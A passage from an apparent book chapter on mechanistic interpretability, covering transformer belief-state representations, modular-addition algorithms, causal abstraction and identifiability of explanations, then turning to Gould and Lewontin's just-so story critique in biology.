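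A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that sum to 1, with the corners standing for certainty about A, B or C. Seeing an A puts the belief in state A between 0.35 and 0.875, wherever the point was before. Each letter therefore maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. The possible two-letter sequences give nine smaller triangles, and the ten-letter sequences give 59,049. The beliefs that an observer can reach form a fractal, a shape that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales.

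### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, reasoned that a network that predicts such strings as well as possible must track the belief state, because two histories that lead to different beliefs will eventually call for different predictions. They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 strings, giving it only the letters. They set *x* = 0.05 and α = 0.85, so the states lasted longer and the letters were more reliable than in the example above.

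The transformer's residual stream had 64 numbers at each position. The researchers recorded these numbers after the last layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to predict the belief state from them. For each of the states A, B and C, the regression finds fixed weights and a constant so that the weighted sum of the 64 numbers, plus the constant, is as close as possible to the state's probability. When the researchers plotted the predictions in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

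A regression with 64 input variables can fit many patterns, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. They repeated the analysis at checkpoints during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it still worked on the other 80%. They also shuffled the labels, pairing each input with another input's belief. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. The shuffled beliefs form exactly the same fractal, so the regression doesn't produce the shape by itself.

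Even with these controls, a regression could recover the same fractal from a network that represented only the next-letter probabilities, because in Mess3 a belief state carries the same information as a prediction of the next letter. With *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, for example, an observer whose belief in state A is *p* should expect the next letter to be A with probability 0.26 + 0.22*p*.

For this reason, the results on another process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), are more informative. RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An observer who knows where each group of three begins and has just seen the first bit can't use it to predict the second, but has to remember it to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them lead to the same next-bit prediction.

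Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these 36 states. These distances matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network keeps distinctions that don't affect its next prediction. No single layer held all of them, though, and the regression succeeded only when the researchers combined the activations from every layer.

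### What attention can do instead

Exact updating is recursive, because each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention works on all positions in parallel, and each head can only take a weighted sum of vectors from them. In a one-layer network, the vector from a letter can depend on the letter and its position, but not on what an observer would have believed when it appeared. A single attention layer can't multiply and renormalise probabilities as Bayes' rule does, although someone using the push-down heuristic would guess that the network does this.

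Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer could do. Imagine an observer who considers each past letter separately, asks how much that letter alone would change the belief about the current state, and adds up the changes:

*r*_d = π + Σ [P(*S*_d | *z*_s) − π], summed over positions *s* = 1 to *d*.

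Here π is the starting belief of 1/3 for each state, and P(*S*_d | *z*_s) is the belief about the state at position *d* based only on the letter at position *s*. Each bracket is a correction that does not depend on the others.

Older letters should count for less, because the process may have moved since. If the belief in state A is *p* now, then one step later, before any new letter, it is

(1 − 2*x*)*p* + *x*(1 − *p*) = *x* + (1 − 3*x*)*p*.

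Subtracting 1/3 from this gives (1 − 3*x*)(*p* − 1/3), so the belief's distance from 1/3 is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at every step, which is 0.55 when *x* = 0.15. A single A raises the belief in state A from 1/3 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. The correction is 0.147 if the A came one step ago and 0.081 if it came two steps ago.

In the network, this shrinking has to come from the attention weights, because a letter contributes the same vector to every later position that attends to it. If the next position gives a letter 20% of its attention, the position after that should give it 11%, and the one after that 6%. The weights should shrink at the same rate whatever the letters are.

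The additive rule agrees with the exact one after a single letter and then drifts away from it:

| Letters so far | Exact belief in state A | Additive belief in state A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| A, A, A | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| A long run of A | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| A, then B | 0.316 | 0.347 |

During the long run of As, the additive rule makes the belief in state A settle too high, because it adds 0.267 for every A, however probable state A already was. Under the exact rule, the chance of a move lowers the belief from 0.818 to 0.600 before each new letter, and another A adds only 0.218, which brings it back to 0.818.

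These figures use the definition in terms of probabilities given above. Piotrowski and colleagues also write the update in a shorter form, which normalises each row of *T*^(*z*) separately and would give 0.522 instead of 0.6 after one A. For Mess3, the shorter form shrinks every correction by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the shape of the fractal or the rate of decay.

### Inside the trained network

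Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with various values of *x* and α, and examined the residual stream at two points. Immediately after attention they found a fractal that differed from the one formed by the exact beliefs. With *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, it closely matched the fractal produced by the additive rule. The attention weights fell by a factor of about 0.55 per step and hardly depended on the letters. The vectors that the head moved between positions formed three clusters, one for each letter, which pointed to the corners of a triangle.

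The second half of the layer, a small feed-forward network, then corrects most of the error. It has no access to the earlier letters, but the sum from attention already reflects which letters came and how long ago. The network only has to bend the triangle in a fixed way, leaving 0.600 unchanged while moving 0.747 to 0.735 and 0.926 to 0.818. After this step the activations closely matched the exact beliefs. The researchers describe the correction as a smooth stretching and squeezing of different regions, but they don't derive it or show how the units carry it out.

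The additive rule fits best when α is between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range. One likely reason is that very reliable letters push the sum out of the triangle. With the values that Shai and colleagues used, two As would give state A an additive "probability" of 1.29, whereas the exact belief is 0.97. A long run of As would take the sum to almost 3.8. An attention head can produce such vectors, since its outputs don't have to be probabilities, but the feed-forward network would then have to correct much more.

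### Which parts came from theory

Piotrowski and colleagues report that they observed how the attention weights decayed, noticed the connection with 1 − 3*x*, and then adopted the additive rule as a working assumption. The decay is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it would be if they had predicted it first.

The assumption also implied that vectors from the same letter should be parallel wherever the letter stands, and that a vector should be shorter if the next position attends to it more. Both predictions held. For example, the second position attended unusually strongly to the first, and the first position's vector was correspondingly short. The theory also implied that the vectors entering the layer should lie along the same lines. They did, but at the first two positions they pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers don't know why.

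A better test comes from processes in which *x* is above 1/3, because 1 − 3*x* is then negative. If *x* = 0.5, the process changes state at every step. Evidence for state A now makes A less likely one step later and more likely two steps later, so the correction changes sign and halves with every step. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Two heads can, if one handles even distances and the other odd distances, with vectors that point the opposite way. Networks with one head did predict worse and represented the beliefs incompletely, while networks with two heads learned the alternating pattern.

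This claim about the network's parts follows from the statistics of the data and one fact about attention, so we can derive it without inspecting a trained network. In resource-rational explanations of human behaviour, the researcher usually has to estimate the limit, whereas here the limit is part of the architecture and its consequences follow exactly.

Other findings did require inspecting the network. The theory of optimal prediction implies that the network must retain the information in a belief state, but not that linear regression can recover it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer for RRXOR, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts the process perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. The theory also doesn't explain why gradient descent arrives at the additive rule rather than some other approximation that attention could perform.

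Longer training may not remove the approximation either. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 Mess3 transformers for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai's group had, and the error in the decoded beliefs kept falling. In another network, trained for 100 million steps, the error reached a minimum, rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that this network may be converging on an approximation that it can represent, since a transformer of finite size can't represent the exact beliefs. This was a single run, but if the suggestion is right, the architecture affects the final solution as well as the course of training.

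### Whether the network uses the beliefs

Shai and colleagues said they had not tested whether their network uses the beliefs they decoded, and a regression can recover information that a network never uses. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) decoded beliefs about four-state processes roughly as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones, probably because recent letters are easy to read from the activations and determine most of the belief.

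In the one-layer networks, earlier letters can affect a prediction only through attention, so any effect they have depends on the sum that attention delivers. Showing this doesn't require an intervention. A four-layer network has many more routes, and only an intervention can show which directions in its residual stream matter.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened in this way on the Mess3 network that Shai's group had trained. They fitted an ordinary linear regression, which recovered the beliefs almost perfectly. They then changed the activations along the directions it had found, to replace one belief with another, and compared the network's output with the prediction the new belief implies. The output hardly changed. More than 90% of the regression's squared weight lay on a single direction in which the activations barely vary.

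They also tried ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so discourages reliance on such directions. It decoded the beliefs less accurately than ordinary regression, with about 40 times the squared error, and the resulting fractal was visibly distorted. But changing the activations along its directions mostly moved the output as the new belief required, with a squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.214 for ordinary regression. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by checking which value steered best, so this success is not entirely independent of the test. A separate method, which searches directly for directions that control the output, provides more persuasive evidence. It found a plane within 29 degrees of the ridge regression's and almost perpendicular to the ordinary regression's.

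The network's predictions therefore depend on something close to a belief state, although the regression that best reproduces the fractal identifies the wrong directions. But the intervention came after the last layer, where only the conversion into letter probabilities remains. Since beliefs and next-letter probabilities carry the same information in Mess3, the experiment can't show that the network uses one belief to compute the next.

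RRXOR would allow a more demanding test. A researcher could change the network's representation of the belief just after the first bit of a group, in a layer that later positions still read from. If the network carries the belief forward, its prediction for the second bit should stay at even odds, while its prediction for the third should flip.

### Larger models and natural text

Mess3 is unusually convenient. Each letter is equally informative, so attention can depend on distance alone. In ordinary text, how much an earlier word matters depends on which word it is. An induction head that copies a surname, for example, has to find the right word however far back it is. Researchers also can't calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary text, because nobody knows the process that generates it.

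The number of dimensions needed to represent a joint belief about several hidden variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes, each of which needs three dimensions before normalisation, into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take only 5 × 2 = 10. For twenty such processes, a joint belief would take about 3.5 billion dimensions and separate beliefs would take 40. In the five-process experiment, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations.

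Keeping a separate belief about each variable loses no information when the variables are independent given the tokens. When the researchers added noise that broke this independence, the networks' representations still compressed to about ten dimensions early in training, and with heavier noise they expanded later. This makes it more plausible that large models could represent beliefs about many things at once, but all the data came from artificial processes.

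Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave sequences from hidden Markov models to language models pre-trained on other data. They decoded the ideal beliefs from Qwen-3-1.7B and found a noisy version of the fractal. Intervening on the decoded beliefs changed the predictions as expected in many layers. But for a process whose state changes slowly, the interventions failed in the first few layers, even where decoding worked well. In OLMo-2-1B, decoding succeeded, but replacing the entire residual vector at a position did not produce the expected prediction.

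*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a similar split in a language model trained to base its recommendations on beliefs. Injecting a belief could change the recommendation to match it, but in upper layers injection no longer had this effect, even though the belief could still be decoded there.

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use a window of recent tokens to approximate the ideal prediction, rather than updating beliefs iteratively. Their account still overlaps a good deal with the constrained update. The additive rule is also a weighted sum over recent letters, and with a factor of 0.55, a letter from eight steps back counts for less than 1% as much as the latest one. When Dai's group trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process, its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor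 from the last eight tokens. Someone who examined a constrained belief update without thinking about beliefs might well describe it as a linear predictor over recent tokens. The belief account adds a reason why the weights fall at the rate they do.

Two studies come closer to natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while nudging the model towards one of eight unrelated features. The active feature usually stayed the same from one token to the next and occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this prose tracked the ideal belief about the active feature moderately well, with an R² of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on prose in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the decodable information therefore concerned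 which feature was active, and only the small gap between the two scores reflected what the first transformer had learned about how the feature moves. The gap disappeared in the text before the first move, where that information doesn't help. Jerpelea did not intervene on the beliefs.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, without planting any such structure beforehand. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test that required position inside the shape to predict the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Levinson could test only one of the five by steering, because the corners of the others had no meaning clear enough to check. That one seems to track whether a text is in the first, second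 or third person. Steering it produced the intended kind of text about 42% of the time, but one of the random groups reached 36%.

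## Why one function can have several mechanisms

The architecture of a one-layer transformer left it few ways to predict Mess3 strings, but many tasks can be done in far more ways. A functional account specifies what a system computes, or how well, and several algorithms may fit it. Chater and Oaksford add that good routes in the travelling salesman problem can differ greatly from each other and from the best route, because such problems have many solutions that no small change would improve.

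The salesman's routes differ slightly in length, but the two multiplying machines give identical answers, even though one uses the school method and the other uses repeated addition. The quality of the answers therefore gives no reason to prefer either machine.

Different systems can perform the same function by different mechanisms, as Fodor stressed in arguing for the autonomy of psychology. Even for a single system, the evidence may fit several incompatible mechanisms, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Researchers have run into both problems in very small networks, even though they can read every number inside those networks.

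### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the result was 12 or more.

Small transformers learn a stranger method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise it as adding angles on a circle. With a modulus of 12, it works like this:

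1. Put each number at its angle on the circle, at 30° per hour. The number 8 goes to 240° and 6 goes to 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0).
2. Multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching rule for sines. The result is (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60°, which is also where 420° falls.
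3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

On one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the networks use several circles at once, between three and eight in Nanda's case. On a circle of frequency 5, every angle is five times as large, and the neighbours of 2 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer, 2, a total score of 2, while the next-highest total is 1.

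Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), named this method the clock and found that similar networks often use another, the pizza. The pizza method averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 8 and 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.433), which points to 210°, halfway between the two numbers. The network then doubles the angle to get 420°, which is the same as 60°. Doubling also gives the right answer for pairs such as 11 and 3, whose average points to 30°, because 30° and 210° both double to 60°.

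An average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, and it gets closer to the centre as the points move apart. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the pizza's score for an answer *c* is therefore

|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *k* is the angle per unit, here 30°. The clock's score is the second factor alone. This gives a simple test. A researcher can keep the sum fixed, vary the difference between the two numbers, and see whether the scores change.

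| Problem (mod 12) | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. Researchers mostly train networks on prime moduli such as 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite. The numbers 0 and 30 are nearly opposite, with a first factor of only 0.03, but the factor is above 0.99 on a circle of twice the frequency. Other circles can therefore compensate for one on which the two numbers are nearly opposite.

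Which method a network learns depends partly on its architecture. Small transformers learn the pizza method if their attention is constant, so that it can only average the two tokens. Zhong's group varied attention strength and network width and found sharp transitions between the two methods. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the pizza method, and according to McCracken and colleagues, a single network could contain both methods.

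Explanations of even these well-studied mechanisms had gaps. Zhong's group checked the feed-forward layer's output for every possible input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle, but this didn't show how. In Craver's terms, "doubles" was a filler word in a mechanism sketch. *Modular addition without black-boxes* fills the gap by treating the layer as approximating an integral. Roughly, each unit responds most to averages that lie in one direction and pushes the output towards twice that angle, and the sum over many units points in the right direction. Accounts of the clock also differ about where the multiplication happens. McCracken's group places it in attention, while *Modular addition without black-boxes* places it in the feed-forward layer.

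### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one do modular addition in smaller pieces. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so one can find 50 + 51 (mod 91) from the remainders the sum leaves when divided by 7 and by 13. Dividing by 7 leaves 3, so the answer is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. Dividing by 13 leaves 10, so the answer is also one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

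Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A prime modulus has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets, but a network can approximate them. With a modulus of 66 and a circle of frequency 11, each step is exactly 60°, so 0, 6 and 12 land on the same point and a unit that reads this circle responds identically to all three. With a modulus of 67, each step is about 59.1°, so numbers that differ by 6 land about 5° apart and the unit responds to them similarly but not identically. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each unit narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and a handful of frequencies is enough to identify the right number.

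McCracken and colleagues studied many networks, including clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks. Units in the first layer nearly always followed a simple wave with a single frequency. In the feed-forward networks, they could replace every unit with a fitted wave and keep 100% accuracy. Their theory also implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks matched this closely. One exception, which they can't explain, is a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding. It learns every possible frequency, about half as many as the modulus.

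The researchers originally expected networks to use exact cosets. They loosened the theory after finding that networks often learned just one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that didn't. The looser version still excludes some methods, such as a lookup table or the programmer's rule of subtracting 12.

McCracken and colleagues explain what an abstract algorithm is with the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network of connected points by visiting all the nearest ones first. Programmers can implement it with different data structures and get very different machine code, but it is still breadth-first search. By the same reasoning, the clock and the pizza differ only in how they implement the same abstract algorithm.

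Whether two networks have the same mechanism seems to depend on the level of description. If we describe them abstractly enough, all networks that add correctly are the same, because they all compute *a* + *b* (mod *n*). Calling two networks the same is therefore informative only to the extent that it rules out other methods. The approximate remainder theorem explains why so many networks can add using only a few frequencies, but not why one of them assigns less confidence to its answer for 9 + 5 than for 1 + 1, which depends on whether the network multiplies or averages. Since a mechanistic explanation concerns parts and operations, it seems better to say that the clock and the pizza are two mechanisms for one abstract algorithm.

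### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

Researchers can also disagree about what a given kind of network does. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues reported one algorithm in networks trained to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). Dashiell Stander and colleagues then trained networks under the same conditions and reported a different algorithm, based on cosets. To settle such disputes, researchers need a standard for judging whether an algorithm describes what a network does.

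The most developed standard is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another and matches each variable with part of the network's internal state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching state.

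The main example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then checks whether the two variables are equal. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the variables are true and false, so the answer is "false". For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, they are false and true, so the answer is also "false".

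The researcher now runs the network on the first input, but overwrites the state matched with the first variable, giving it the value that state has for the second input. If the match is right, both variables are now false, and the network should answer "true". As with the carried digit in 27 × 32, neither input gives that answer by itself. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that turn out as predicted is the interchange intervention accuracy. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 swaps to try for each variable.

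Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and every swap succeeded. In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many units that also do other things. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates the activations to line the variable up with a few of the new axes. It uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible.

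### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these leave only one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. For example, if all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither number is identifiable. Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively.

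One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute XOR, with the intermediate values each would need:

| Input A | Input B | Method 1: at least one | Method 1: not both | Method 2: only A | Method 2: only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
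| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Method 1 outputs 1 if both of its checks succeed, and method 2 outputs 1 if either does. Of the ways to match these methods with the network's activations, 159 passed every swap test, including at least one for each method.

They also worked in the opposite direction, deleting units and connections in every possible combination. In 85 cases the remaining part, called a circuit, still computed XOR perfectly. They then matched each remaining unit to a logic gate it could be computing, given what the units before it computed. There were 536 ways to do this per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

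A single unit can be read as computing different functions, depending on which activations count as 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The unit computes "at least one input is 1" if the cut-off is 0.25, and "both inputs are 1" if it is 0.65. Later units limit which cut-offs make sense, but often more than one remains.

Widening the networks' hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

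These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, the researchers list the four algorithms, out of 56 candidates, that passed the swapping test. All four amount to "at least one, but not both". Two use the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged, and the other two only repeat one of the checks. Swapping therefore arguably left a single algorithm for that network, with some doubt about which units carry it out. The circuit method produced 114,230 readings of the same network, but they only had to be consistent with the activations and did not have to pass the swapping test.

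XOR is also extremely simple, with only four possible inputs. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This agrees with Carvalho and Lampinen's argument that richer tasks rule out more algorithms. But Méloux and colleagues still found many explanations when they trained a larger network on a more realistic task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

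Several of these circuits may be real at once. Networks often contain several routes to the same output, and when researchers remove one, another can take over. A network with two copies of the pizza circuit has two working circuits, and neither is the only true one. Two readings of the same unit, by contrast, make conflicting claims about what that unit computes.

### When the mapping does the work

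How strict a swapping test is depends on how freely a researcher may match an algorithm's variables with a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restrictions on this mapping, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that every possible output can be reached from some state of each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

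The multiplying machines illustrate why the result holds. Suppose a network computes 27 × 32 by the school method, and a researcher wants to show that it adds 27 thirty-two times. Every layer still contains enough information to recover both numbers. A complicated mapping can recover them, calculate that the running total after ten additions would be 270, and label the network's state accordingly. The researcher then swaps in 230, the running total from 23 × 32. The adding machine would add 27 another 22 times and answer 824, so the mapping only has to select a state that makes the network answer 824. The network passes the test because the mapping does the repeated addition.

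Sutter and colleagues then showed that a neural network can learn such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", which should end with "Ana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, recording whether the names came in the order Ana, Ben, Ana or Ana, Ben, Ben. With flexible mappings, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although they can't do the task. The flexible mappings also hid differences between layers. In small networks trained on a version of the shapes task, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, whereas non-linear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer.

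One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search, because they are too simple to compute much of the answer themselves. In a model with 410 million weights, the success of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mappings succeeded almost perfectly from the start. But some networks, such as Rick Goldstein's hand-built RRXOR transformer, store information non-linearly, and a linear test would miss what they compute. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these can contribute to the answer.

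Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. The flexible mappings handled new sentences with familiar names but did badly with names that had not appeared in training. They had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding where the model represents their order. This test seems the more useful of the two, since it doesn't require knowing in advance how a network stores information. However, the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and a test can easily fall short of that, as the one with familiar names did.

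### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. It lists cases in which popular methods gave convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

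Their simplest remedy is to run the same method on the trained network and on copies with new random weights. If *B* is the number of random copies, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p*-value means that random copies rarely do as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since a single tie raises *p* to 0.095.

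Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, an older language model. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on random copies. When they trained probes to predict parts of speech, those on the middle layers did beat the random copies, so the control rules out some findings but not all. Random layers still pass on a lot of information about their input, which is why Abdullah X could decode beliefs from untrained transformers and probably why probes can succeed on random copies of BERT.

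Méloux and colleagues call this control a very low bar. It can show that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that it is better than competing explanations. Many incompatible explanations of a trained XOR network might all score higher than any explanation of a random network.

One proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. These choices determine whether there is a single best explanation. If there isn't, researchers should report the whole range of explanations that fit, as they would report a margin of error. This would make researchers more honest about the uncertainty in many of their claims, but it requires a way to survey that range, and nobody can list all the candidate circuits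 in a large model.

### Whether one explanation is enough

It may not matter that several explanations remain. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks could similarly be judged by whether they help people predict and control what a network does.

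This attitude is reasonable as long as the surviving explanations lead to the same predictions about anything anyone might want to do. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same right answers, but they differ in which problems are hard for a network and in what happens if someone changes its internal states. An engineer who had the wrong explanation might not notice until an intervention failed.

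A functional account can help here by supplying a hypothesis before the search begins. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 explanations and each has a 1% chance of passing the tests by luck. About ten will pass even if all are wrong, whereas a single wrong explanation chosen beforehand has only a 1% chance of passing. One such hypothesis is that some Mess3 networks need two attention heads. The advantage disappears if the researcher fixes the algorithm in advance but leaves the mapping unrestricted.

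## The just-so story objection in biology and psychology

A functional hypothesis helps the search for a mechanism only if there is some evidence for it, and people can think of a plausible purpose for almost anything. Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) tell children how animals got their odd features. The elephant, for instance, has a long trunk because a crocodile once pulled a young elephant's nose. In 1978 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould borrowed Kipling's title for evolutionary explanations that he considered equally untested. Critics have since used the phrase against theories in psychology, and Naomi Saphra has raised a similar objection to explanations of neural networks.

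A just-so story may well be true, but nobody can tell because nobody has tested it against rival accounts of the same trait.

### Spandrels and bluebirds

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, developed the objection with an example from architecture. The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. They point out that any dome on rounded arches creates such spaces, and that the artists at St Mark's made good use of them. Each of the four spandrels contains a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man pours water into the narrowing corner. The design fits so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold the mosaics, but a spandrel's current use in displaying an evangelist doesn't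 explain why the spandrel is there.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that builders had other ways to fill those corners and may have chosen this one because it offers a good surface for mosaics. If so, the example is weaker than it looks. To find out, we would have to study how people built domes, because the mosaics would fit the spaces equally well whether or not builders chose the shape for that reason.

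Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists regularly made the visitor's mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Biologists divide an organism into traits and explain each one as something that natural selection designed for a use.
2. If a trait seems badly designed, they call it a compromise with the needs of other traits, so bad design also counts as adaptation.
3. If one adaptive account fails, they look for another adaptive account instead of a different kind of explanation.
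4. They accept an account once it is plausible and consistent with natural selection.
5. An imaginative person can always produce a plausible adaptive account.
6. So the fact that biologists have accepted such an account is poor evidence that it is true.

Even the first step can go wrong. The human chin results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw, so although it looks like a trait, selection may never have acted on it as a unit. Gould and Lewontin illustrate the third step with the zigzag edges of some clam shells. Biologists once thought the zigzags strengthened the shell, and later that they sieved out large particles. Gould and Lewontin allow that the newer account may be right, but ask why biologists should always look for another purpose when one is rejected.

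Their most detailed case is David Barash's experiment on mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away looking for food. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males were very aggressive towards the dummy and fairly aggressive towards their own mates. Later they were less aggressive towards the dummy and hardly aggressive at all towards their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it could still deprive them of offspring, and relax once the eggs are there.

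Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males had simply learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to other males for the first time after the eggs appeared. If he was right, these males should leave their mates alone. If familiarity explains the decline, they should be as aggressive as the first males were at the start.

Another group then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and never saw a male attack his mate after inspecting the dummy. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his partner away might not find another, and concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it. The new suggestion could have been tested by counting the unpaired females of each species, and it was a mistake to treat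 it as a success for the theory before anyone had done so.

### What else could explain a trait

The third premise would do little harm if adaptation were the only serious possibility. Gould and Lewontin list several others:

| Alternative | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance | In a small population, a slightly harmful gene can spread by luck |
| Side effect of selection for something else | Selecting mice for body size also changes their brains |
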